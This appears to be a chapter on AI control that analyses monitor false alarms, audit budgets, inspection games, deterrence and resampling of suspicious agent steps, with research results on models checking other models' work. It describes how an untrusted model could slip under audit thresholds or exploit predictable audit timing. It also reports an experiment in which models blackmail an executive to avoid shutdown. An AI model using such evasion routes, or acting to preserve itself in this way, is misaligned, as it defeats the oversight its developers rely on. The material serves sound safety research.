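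Some acts can also do more damage than others. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the example of a thief who steals nuclear material in small amounts. The last theft may be worth far more than the others because it gives him enough material for a bomb, and he keeps the rewards of earlier thefts even if an inspector catches him later. The number of attempts up to the decisive one is therefore what matters to an overseer.

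The speed of the attempts also matters. In arms control, *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a *critical time*, the longest inspectors can take to detect illegal activity if an agreement is to meet its objectives. If the coding agent makes all 20 changes to the login system in an hour and uses the weakness at once, a review the next morning comes after the critical time. The 88% is then only the chance that the company discovers the attack afterwards.

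### False alarms when misconduct is rare

A developer can catch more bad steps by lowering the level of suspicion at which the monitor flags a step, but this also produces more false alarms. Suppose agents take a million steps a day, of which ten are bad, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags nine of the ten bad steps and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is real. If reviewers check 50 randomly chosen flags a day, they will find a bad step about once every 22 days on average. Checking 50 random steps a day without the monitor, they would find one about every 2,000 days. The monitor therefore helps, but reviewers still miss almost all the bad steps.

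People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the effect for software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Its example is a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that recognised all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

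Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detection system much more than the detection rate does. When he lowered the detection rate from 100% to 70% and kept the false-alarm rate at 1 in 100,000, the share of alarms that were real fell only from about 67% to 58%. He expected the problem to grow, since faster computers produce more records while intrusions are unlikely to increase at the same rate. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, whose harmless steps increase as companies use them more. Axelsson also believed that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will soon ignore every alarm.

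*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm takes a lot of resources but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies for responding to alarms. Waiting is reasonable when later evidence can settle the matter with little effort, as with the second flag above, but it does little against an act that causes its damage immediately.

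### What an audit budget of 50 requires

With a million steps and time to examine 50 flags, the developer can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 50 in a million, or 0.005%. If nine of the 50 flags are real cases, only 41 can be false alarms, and the limit falls to about 0.004%. The developer therefore has to set the threshold by how many flags it can examine, rather than by how suspicious a step ought to look before somebody examines it.

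The monitor's performance at a comfortable threshold says little about its performance at this one. Suppose the suspicion scores of harmless steps follow a bell curve, and those of bad steps follow the same curve shifted upwards. A shift of about 3.6 standard deviations produces the 90% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Raising the threshold then has these effects:

| False-alarm rate | False flags a day | Bad steps flagged, of ten | Share of flags that are real |
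|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.0 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.0 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4.6 | 4% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 3.9 | 7% |

This monitor is excellent by the usual standards. It scores a random bad step higher than a random harmless one 99.5% of the time. But with 50 audits a day, reviewers see only about four of the ten bad steps. To keep the detection rate at 90%, the score curves for bad and harmless steps would have to be about 5.2 standard deviations apart.

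Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and the audit's success depends on how the monitor ranks the most suspicious steps. A small number of harmless but strange steps can take up the whole review budget if they score highest. Coarse scores cause a similar problem. If the monitor gives its highest score to 2,000 steps, including all nine that it recognises, the reviewers have to choose 50 of the 2,000 at random, and on most days they will find none of the nine.

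To avoid an audit, an untrusted model only has to make its bad step look less suspicious than the fiftieth most suspicious step of the day, which is easier than making it look harmless. The more odd but innocent work other agents produce, the more suspicious the bad step can look without being audited.

Testing a monitor at such a threshold takes a lot of data. In a test with 10,000 harmless steps, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.005% will usually raise no false alarms. But a monitor with a rate of 0.03% also has about a 5% chance of raising none, and in use it would produce 300 false flags a day, six times the budget. Telling the two apart requires hundreds of thousands of harmless steps that resemble real work.

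A second, more expensive monitor could reread the 10,000 flags. If it also had a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about eight real cases and 100 false ones would remain. That is close to what 50 reviews a day can handle. However, the second monitor will often flag a harmless step for the same reason the first did, so correlated errors reduce this benefit too.

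### Inspectors and violators

The calculations so far treat the number of bad steps as fixed, but a violator may decide when or whether to act in response to the inspections. Dresher (1962) studied this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. He modelled an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. His model allows for a violator who tampers with what the inspector samples to lower the chance of detection. Such problems became known as *inspection games*. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) treat them in *Inspection Games* as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the inspector has to use limited resources strategically.

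The smallest interesting case has two days, one inspection and a violator who wants to act once. Suppose the inspector loses one point for an undetected violation and gains one for catching the violator. If she always inspects on the same day, he acts on the other. If he can see whether she came on the first day, he can act safely on the second once she has used her inspection, so she should save it for the second day more often than not. By von Stengel's formula, she should inspect on the first day with probability 1/3, and she then loses a third of a point on average. If he couldn't see her visits, she could choose the day by tossing a coin, and her average loss would be zero.

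An overseer with 50 audits a day must also choose when to use them. If the agent can tell that the audits have run out by noon, it can misbehave in the afternoon without risking an audit. The overseer can avoid this by keeping the timing of its audits secret or by holding some in reserve.

In von Stengel's more general game, a violator may act several times for different rewards. The inspector's optimal probability of inspecting on a given day depends on how many days and inspections remain and on the severity of the penalty, but not on how many violations have already succeeded, which she usually cannot know. This would help an AI developer, who also doesn't know what earlier monitoring has missed. But the model assumes that an inspection always detects a violation committed that day, and no monitor or reviewer is that reliable.

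### The detection rate that deters

An inspection regime can also work by making violations unattractive. Let *g* be what a violator gains from an undetected violation and *L* what it loses if caught, with legal behaviour worth zero. If the probability of detection is *D*, a violation is worth (1 − *D*) × *g* − *D* × *L* on average. This is negative, so that behaving well is the better choice, when

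*D > g / (g + L)*

Avenhaus (2004) derives this condition in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state that might break an arms treaty. If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is just enough to remove the incentive. The chance has to be 50% if the loss and gain are equal, and 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. So a weak monitor may deter small misconduct that carries a large penalty but fail to deter a single act with an enormous payoff.

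For an AI developer, *D* is the product of coverage, detection rate and timely response. When *D* is 65%, as in the earlier example, the loss must be a little more than half the gain. When poor coverage reduces *D* to 7%, the loss must be about 13 times the gain.

False alarms raise the required detection rate because they make good behaviour less worthwhile. If an honest party suffers a false alarm with probability *α* and loses *F* each time, *D* has to exceed (*g* + *αF*) / (*g* + *L*). With *g* = 1, *L* = 4 and *F* = 2, a false-alarm probability of 30% raises the required detection rate from 20% to 32%. A developer that restricts an agent after every flag, without first confirming it, therefore weakens the agent's reason to behave. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both inspector and inspected want to avoid false alarms, so their interests are not entirely opposed.

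The inspector must also keep inspecting when everyone behaves. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If every passenger paid, checks would waste money, but if nobody checked, passengers would stop paying. At equilibrium, inspectors check just often enough to make passengers indifferent between paying and not paying, and a few still travel without a ticket. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors check 5% of passengers. An inspector does better if she can credibly announce in advance how often she will check, and then does so. Avenhaus and von Stengel both find that this kind of commitment leads the inspected party to behave legally, in von Stengel's game for as long as inspections remain.

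The Munich figures also show how the calculation can go wrong. Inspectors checked about as often as the theory recommends, but the fines covered only about half the cost of inspection. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. These passengers were much less likely than average to be caught, and a model that can recognise when it is being monitored would have the same advantage.

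When a violation becomes more profitable the longer it lasts, the timing of checks matters too. Avenhaus considers a facility that inspectors examine thoroughly at the end of each year. Without other checks, the penalty must exceed the profit from a full year of undetected violation to deter it. A single reliable check halfway through the year limits any violation to six months before detection, so the penalty need only exceed half the year's profit. If the violator cannot observe when the check takes place, a penalty of about 37% of the year's profit is enough. A company that reviews old transcripts could get a similar benefit from reviewing them at unpredictable times.

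### What deterrence assumes about a model's motives

A state that considers breaking a treaty presumably compares what it could gain with what it could lose, but an AI model may not. The deterrence condition applies only if the violator chooses between actions by their expected results, has a reasonably accurate idea of the detection rate, and cares about the penalty. If the model doesn't mind what the developer can do to it, *L* is zero and the required detection rate is 100%. A model that expects its developer to replace it next month anyway may also have little to lose.

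Deterrence has no effect on honest mistakes, and it works on shortcuts only if the model weighs the risk before taking them. If training has made a shortcut habitual, the model may take it without considering who is watching. Avenhaus's ticket model can include passengers who left their monthly ticket at home, and he reports that adding them barely changes the results. But the other passengers in his model do respond to incentives, and it is unclear how far today's AI models do.

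Officials in arms control often complained that game theorists assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replied that the only way to show that honesty is the best course is to work out the consequences of cheating. An AI developer can use the same argument to justify planning as though its model might be hostile, but the argument does not show that penalties would influence a real model. A developer who is unsure whether they would work should rely on monitoring to catch and stop misconduct, and treat deterrence as a possible bonus.

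### Deciding when to oversee

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study how to use limited oversight when the agent is cooperative. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks for help, and at the same time the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can replace the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both sides receive the same reward, which subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that, if some safe way of acting exists, the safe arrangement with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither side can reduce the penalties for oversight by changing only its own behaviour without making the outcome unsafe.

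The first test used a small grid world where an agent learned a route and patches of lava then appeared on it. The overseer could recognise lava but knew nothing about the agent's goal, and it intervened by choosing a random safe move. Even so, the pair learned to avoid all violations, while the rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28%. In the second test, two language models with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human overseer in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent asked for help at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky points and 2.7% of safe ones.

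In the grid world, the penalty is 50 points for a violation and 0.2 for asking and overseeing together, so one violation is as bad as 250 interventions. Intervening is therefore worthwhile if it prevents a violation more than once in 250 times. With these penalties, the 10,000 flags in the first row of the table would not be worth reviewing, since one in 1,100 is real. The 1,000 flags in the second row would be, since about one in 144 is real. If the harm were as bad as 100,000 reviews, even the 10,000 flags would be worth reviewing, and the developer's problem would then be a lack of reviewers.

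The Oversight Game cannot replace an inspection game when the agent is untrusted. If the agent chooses to act on its own, the human cannot overrule it, so a model with something to hide would never ask. Overman and Bayati deliberately introduced this restriction on the human to study why an agent would defer. The experiment with language models also had no human overseer, so it shows that two models can learn to coordinate in this way, but not whether people would do as well.

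### Acting on a confirmed detection

How much it helps to catch an agent once depends on how the developer responds. In the earlier example, an agent attempts 20 harmful changes against a monitor with *p* = 0.1 and independent misses. If the developer only reverts each change it catches, an average of 18 changes get through. If it stops the agent at the first confirmed case, the average falls to about eight.

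Inspection games differ on whether play continues after a violator is caught. Von Stengel's game ends with the first detection, on the grounds that an identified violator will be watched much more closely. In Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game*, a smuggler can act more than once against a customs inspector, and the game continues after he is caught. A company that reverts the agent's change and lets the agent carry on is in the same position as that inspector, and it loses most of the benefit of having to catch misconduct only once.

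A confirmed case is also evidence about which kinds of misconduct the monitor can recognise. With the Beta curve above, a detection at the first attempt raises the expected detection rate for that kind from 10% to 55%. The company can search the agent's earlier work for the same pattern and tell the monitor what to look for. Such an instruction can make a large difference, as a single added sentence did in *The Oversight Gap*. But it helps only with kinds of misconduct that somebody has already found, and people will not find the kinds that the monitor never flags unless they also audit some of the steps it did not flag.

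## What is gained by redrawing a suspicious step

A language model writes roughly a word at a time, choosing each word at random with probabilities that depend on the text before it. If the developer restores exactly the text that came before a suspicious step and runs the model again, its random choices may lead to a different step. Each version is called a *draw*. The model has no memory of its first attempt, unlike an employee asked to redo a piece of work, who remembers the first version and may guess why the supervisor is asking. The developer can use a new draw to replace the suspicious step, or compare several draws to learn what else the model might have done.

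### Drawing until the monitor accepts

In the simplest form of replacement, the developer keeps drawing until the monitor accepts a step, and carries out that one. Let *b* be the share of draws that are bad (the base rate), *d* the monitor's detection rate and *a* its false-alarm rate. The monitor accepts a bad draw with probability 1 − *d*, so bad draws that it accepts make up *b*(1 − *d*) of the total. Harmless draws that it accepts make up (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*). The share of bad steps among those accepted is therefore

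*b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − a)]*

Suppose 10% of the coding agent's draws on a task are bad, and the monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of 1,000 draws, 100 are bad, and the monitor accepts 20 of them. It also accepts 810 of the 900 harmless draws. So 20 of the 830 accepted draws, or 2.4%, are bad.

More draws do not lower this figure, because the monitor is as likely to miss a bad draw on the tenth attempt as on the first. They only raise the chance that the monitor accepts something, from 83% with one draw to 99.5% with three. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the equivalent result for right and wrong answers: the chance of submitting a right answer is the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts any answer at all.

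Redrawing flagged steps gets more tasks finished than blocking them all, but is slightly less safe. Over 100 such tasks, blocking lets through two bad steps on average and leaves 17 tasks unfinished. Redrawing finishes those 17 as well, but lets through an average of 0.4 more bad steps.

Redrawing can still improve safety indirectly. A false alarm leads only to another draw, so the developer can set a much lower threshold for flagging steps. Suppose the monitor's scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier table. If the developer lowers the threshold until the monitor flags half of all harmless draws, it will also flag about 98% of bad ones. Only 0.4% of accepted steps are then bad, but the agent needs about 2.2 draws per accepted step instead of 1.2.

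Iyengar found a similar trade-off in data on software repairs. When the agent had one attempt at each repair, a filter that rejected doubtful ones reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it discarded good repairs without replacing them. Iyengar's method for choosing a threshold used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more.

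### The ceiling in experiments

The limit on redrawing became well known through work on getting better answers from weak models. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs and accepted those that passed a small set of tests. They then used a larger set of hidden tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Some wrong programs passed the small set, so accuracy had a ceiling no matter how many programs the models wrote. For several weaker models, that ceiling was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model.

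Later work confirmed the ceiling with other kinds of checkers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used the same 12 models as solvers and checkers, and let each solver try up to ten times. They subtracted the solver's accuracy without a checker from the share of accepted answers that were right. This difference predicted how much redrawing helped, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three. Models gained least from checking their own answers, so an agent approving its own redraws would be a poor substitute for a monitor.

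The ceiling also moves when the developer replaces the agent. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of accepted programs was wrong when weaker models had written them. But Iyengar found that wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests when a stronger model had written them. The tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. These findings can both be true, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but the ones it still makes are harder to detect. In the formula, *b* and *d* both fall. With deliberate misconduct, *b* need not fall as the agent gets stronger, so the developer cannot rely on a lower *b* to offset the lower *d*.

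Asking for a second opinion on the same draw does not reliably get past the ceiling. In Iyengar's data on mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one therefore slightly increased the acceptance rate for wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. Nine verdicts did help on difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less.

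### Steps accepted after several rejections

The 2.4% figure applies when every task carries the same 10% risk. If the risk is concentrated in certain tasks, redrawing can do harm. Suppose every draw is bad on one task in ten, perhaps because something in the task gives the agent a reason to misbehave, and every draw is harmless on the other nine. A step that the monitor accepts on the first draw still has a 2.4% chance of being bad. The chance rises to 16% for a step accepted on the second draw and 61% for one accepted on the third, because harmless tasks rarely need a third draw. If the developer keeps drawing without limit, and the monitor's misses are independent, the monitor eventually accepts a bad step on every bad task, so one task in ten ends badly, as it would without a monitor.

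Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect in their programming problems, most of which were either easy or hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, and programs that passed on the remaining hard ones were more likely to be wrong. With the values they measured for one small model, their formulas imply that about 16% of programs accepted on the first draw are wrong, compared with about 58% of those accepted on the third.

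They also found that if a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five draws or fewer for the four models they compared, even with no penalty for extra draws. If the harm was large enough, it was best not to use the model at all. They found the effect much weaker for some families of models and could not explain why. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in mathematical reasoning, where human experts rechecked accepted answers and found more errors among those that had taken many draws. Language models used as judges underestimated the problem.

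Repeated rejection is evidence, however. In the example with one bad task in ten, a first rejection means a 47% chance that the task is one of the bad ones, and a second rejection raises this to 88%. A developer with few auditors could send them a case only after two rejections in a row. But the developer would then overlook an agent that misbehaves only occasionally, since its second draw would probably be harmless. If the developer discards the first draw, nobody learns that the agent attempted misconduct.

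Redrawing can also fail because the monitor rejects everything. Stroebl and colleagues considered wrongful rejections less serious, since the developer can always draw again, and they were unsure whether a checker ever rejects every correct answer in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs written by language models, found that this is common. Programs that rejected everything on their task accounted for 88% to 96% of all wrongful rejections, and they made up about a third of one batch of 222 programs. With such a checker, an agent would redraw forever, so the developer needs to limit the number of draws and have a person decide what happens when the agent reaches that limit.

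### Choosing the least suspicious draw

A developer can avoid endless redrawing by using the method Shah and colleagues describe, which is to carry out the least suspicious of several candidates. The result then depends much more on how reliable the monitor is about the steps it rates least suspicious than on its average performance. Iyengar tested this kind of choice with a score that combined many judges. On the mathematics problems, the best-scored answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when answers were redrawn until a judge accepted one. On the science questions, the best-scored answer was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than relying on a single judge.

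This method can turn a rare blind spot into a frequent failure. If one draw in a hundred contains a fault that the monitor rates less suspicious than any honest work, a developer who draws one candidate runs the faulty step 1% of the time. With ten candidates, that rises to almost 10%, because the faulty draw is chosen whenever it appears.

### What differences between draws reveal

Redrawing also lets the developer compare versions. If a fault appears in each draw with probability *q*, independently of the others, all five draws contain it with probability *q*⁵. That is 0.00001 when *q* is 0.1 and 0.59 when *q* is 0.9. The developer will therefore almost certainly have a clean version to set beside the faulty one if the fault is occasional, but will often have none if the agent produces the fault nearly every time.

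Redrawing can also expose a risk when the first draw was harmless. If an agent copies a password into a log file in one draw out of ten, there is a 41% chance that it will do so in at least one of five draws. The monitor must still recognise the copied password when it appears.

A reviewer has to compare what the drafts do. An honest programmer can repair a payment page in many ways, so differences alone are not suspicious. But if four drafts change only the payment page and the fifth also changes the login code, the reviewer can ask why the repair would need that extra change.

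Researchers studying factual errors have developed a way to measure such disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, addressed the false statements that models make with apparent confidence. The method asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital of France" count as one answer. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

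*−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ*

The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they divide evenly between two meanings, and 2.3 if ten answers have ten different meanings. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims by checking whether each of 25 redraws supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A developer could use the same check to test an agent's statement that a function "is used only on the help page".

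The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats. Sebastian Farquhar, one of its inventors, acknowledged this in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), adding that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is confidently and systematically wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 further draws all gave the same wrong answer. On errors that varied between draws, semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one 82% to 92% of the time. On self-consistent errors the figure was only 36% to 54%, where 50% is chance. That failure follows almost directly from the definition, since answers that all agree have an entropy of zero. The more informative result is that, across nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models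 made far fewer errors that varied, but their self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. If this continues in the much larger models now in use, redrawing will expose a smaller share of mistakes as models get stronger.

A second model can help with the errors that remain. When one model in the study made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is more encouraging than the earlier findings on correlated errors, but the standard for a shared error is also stricter, since the second model has to repeat the mistake in every draw. Even a weaker second model added some information. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model, and it ranked self-consistent errors correctly 82.5% of the time. Adding signals from another developer's 3-billion-parameter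 model raised this to 84.5%.

All these experiments concern honest mistakes. An agent with a fixed goal may pursue it in nearly every sample, which would make its misconduct as consistent as the errors that semantic entropy misses. Control researchers have still found that resampling can help against deliberately hostile models.

### Finding what caused an action

Developers can also redraw a model's reasoning from a chosen sentence onwards. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this in *Thought Branches* to test whether the reasons a model writes down influence what it does. In their main scenario, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him. Their reasoning often includes statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reviewer might well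 take for the motive.

Macar and colleagues collected 20 such cases from each of four models. They removed each sentence of the reasoning in turn and let the model continue from that point 100 times. They then compared how often the continuations ended in blackmail or a milder response. Because a model often repeats a deleted idea later, they kept redrawing until the idea no longer appeared.

Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four redraws, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The statements about survival seem to have been justifications for the models' actions rather than causes of them, though Macar and colleagues caution that a motive might influence a model without appearing in its text.

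If an agent has already written a plan into its reasoning, redrawing only the final command leaves the plan in place, and the next draw will probably follow it. The developer would do better to redraw from before the plan. Macar and colleagues found that replacing a sentence with one the model had produced itself, such as an expression of doubt, changed the model's behaviour much more than inserting a sentence written by a person. In some cases, such replacements eliminated blackmail.

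In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected cases where its reasoning never mentioned the hint. They then copied parts of that reasoning into the same question without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the old reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Usually no single sentence was responsible, so a monitor looking for one incriminating line would have found nothing.

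### Conditions for redrawing

A redraw can replace a step only before the step takes effect, so the monitor must read the step while the agent waits. A monitor that reads transcripts the next morning can use redraws only to investigate.

The developer must also be able to restore the situation in which the agent acted, including the conversation, files, running programs and any notes the agent keeps. On an isolated test machine, the developer can save a copy of all this before each step. Outside services are harder to restore, because the developer cannot undo a request that another company's server has already answered. If the first attempt leaves a file behind, a difference between the two draws may come from that file rather than from chance.

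The amount of extra computation depends mainly on how many steps the developer redraws. If agents take a million steps a day and the monitor flags 1% of them, drawing each flagged step four more times adds 40,000 draws, or about 4%. Drawing every step five times would multiply the computation used for generation by five. In a University of Oxford article, Yarin Gal, senior author on the semantic entropy paper, called such computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. The causal tests need far more computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a 50-sentence chain of thought needs 5,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

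Running the draws in parallel shortens the wait but uses just as much compute. A company that can't pause every step can pause those it couldn't undo, such as sending data outside its network, and let ordinary code changes go ahead.

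## Experiments on whether models check answers better than they produce them

Redrawing, like every other use of a monitor, works only if the monitor can tell bad steps from good ones. Complexity theory explains why checking is easier when an answer comes with a short certificate, but most of a coding agent's work comes with none. We need experiments to find out whether language models still check work better than they produce it. Researchers have mostly used exam questions, whose right answers are known, so that they can count a checker's mistakes.

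### Fifteen models as solvers and checkers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both solvers and checkers. The questions, drawn from 12 benchmarks, were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each model attempted every question 64 times. The researchers selected eight of each model's attempts at each question, four right and four wrong where possible, and every model then judged the selected attempts from all 15 models. The checker read the question and the worked solution without an answer key, wrote out its reasoning and judged the solution correct or incorrect.

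The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a checker rejects, which the paper calls the true negative rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detection rate and the share of right answers that the checker accepts, so a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

### Hard questions cause false alarms

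Checkers accepted correct answers more often on easy questions than on hard ones, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong answers. This seems to be because checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags match again. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, acting as the checker, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o wrongly rejected an answer to a hard question, its reasoning contained this kind of mistake.

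On multiple-choice questions, this habit can make a checker less accurate than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always settles on a wrong one. It rejects every right answer and accepts the half of the wrong answers that match its own, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions.

A monitor with the same habit would raise most of its false alarms on the agent's hardest work. A company most needs a strong agent for this work, and reviewers take longest to audit it.

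### Stronger solvers make less visible errors

To compare solvers fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured detection only on questions that every solver had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would be no more than 58.5%. Detection fell as solvers got stronger in all three subjects and for nearly all checkers. The same decline appeared when the researchers changed the instructions, used a checker with 235 billion parameters or let checkers reason at length.

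Weak solvers often make errors that are easy to spot. Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers chosen from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that the sum is odd if exactly one of them is 2, but then counted that case among the even sums and got a probability of 1. A checker can see this contradiction without solving the problem. Strong solvers more often overlooked a case early on and reasoned consistently from there. Zhou and colleagues had another model examine 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing answers, and these flaws became rarer as solvers improved.

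This result bears most directly on a widening capability gap, because only the solver improves while the questions and the checker stay the same. The developer can choose which tasks to hand over and which monitor to use, but a stronger agent's errors are harder to spot. A company that upgrades its coding agent therefore has to measure the monitor's detection rate again on the new agent's errors, because the old rate may no longer hold.

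The fall in detection from 68% to 17% may exaggerate the effect of the solver's strength, since the checker and the stronger solver are both Qwen models. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and found that more accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. But a shared family cannot explain why detection also fell for checkers from other developers.

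*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found similar evidence in newer models. It measured how well a model's justification lets a reader judge whether its answer is right, and compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with four much stronger ones, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3. On primary-school mathematics problems, some of the stronger models scored much lower than the small ones when justifying wrong answers, but about the same when justifying right ones.

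### When a better checker helps

Across all questions, the models that solved more problems were also better checkers. On questions of medium difficulty, the correlation between solving and checking was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, where only 20% to 30% of attempts succeeded, better solvers were no longer better checkers. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of these problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% when checking answers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything but differed by about ten points as checkers, so a model that can solve a problem may still miss the flaw in someone else's solution.

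Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong answers. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the solver got stronger, because neither caught many of a strong solver's errors. With strong solvers, either filter raised the share of right answers by at most about ten percentage points. On the reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-7B caught more of the strongest solver's errors than GPT-4o did. So if upgrading the agent lowers the detection rate, a modest upgrade of the monitor may not restore it.

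Using a weaker agent may work better. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B outperformed Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. The smaller model made more errors, but GPT-4o detected more of them. If this carried over to agents, a company could accept slightly worse performance in exchange for work that its monitor can judge.

Checking an answer can also take fewer tokens (words or parts of words) than producing one. GPT-4o used an average of 482 tokens to solve a problem and 193 to judge Qwen3-4B's solution to it. With this filter, Qwen3-4B's answers were right 95.4% of the time, compared with 95.2% for GPT-4o's own answers. But Qwen3-4B scored 93.8% without the filter, so there were few errors to catch.

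### Frontier models and olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on much harder work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in 2025, wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps from 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without adequate support. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

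Each of the three models then judged its own steps. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

The comparison sets a low bar, though. A checker that accepts every step is right whenever the step is correct, so its checking rate equals the solving rate. To beat that rate, a checker only has to reject more bad steps than good ones. The comparison is also between two abilities of the same model, so a weaker monitor that checks better than it writes may still check too poorly for the stronger model's work.

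The detection and false-alarm rates are more informative. They can be calculated from the two summary scores that Pandit and colleagues give for each checker:

| Checker | Bad steps detected | Good steps wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 2% |

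The weakest checkers raise the fewest false alarms because they accept almost everything. Qwen2.5-72B's detection rate for bad steps here was about as low as its rate for Qwen3-32B's errors in the study by Zhou and colleagues. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two expressions were always equal but had shown it for only one value. Another open checker, Seed-OSS-36B, approved the step without mentioning the gap.

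The open model gpt-oss-20B, which has only about 20 billion parameters, detected more bad steps than Claude Sonnet 4, a more encouraging result for weak overseers. On a 100-point score that combines accepting good steps with rejecting bad ones, gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 with little reasoning to 70.9 with a lot. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick judgements hardly helped. A developer can make up for some of a monitor's weakness by letting it reason longer about each step, if the agent can wait.

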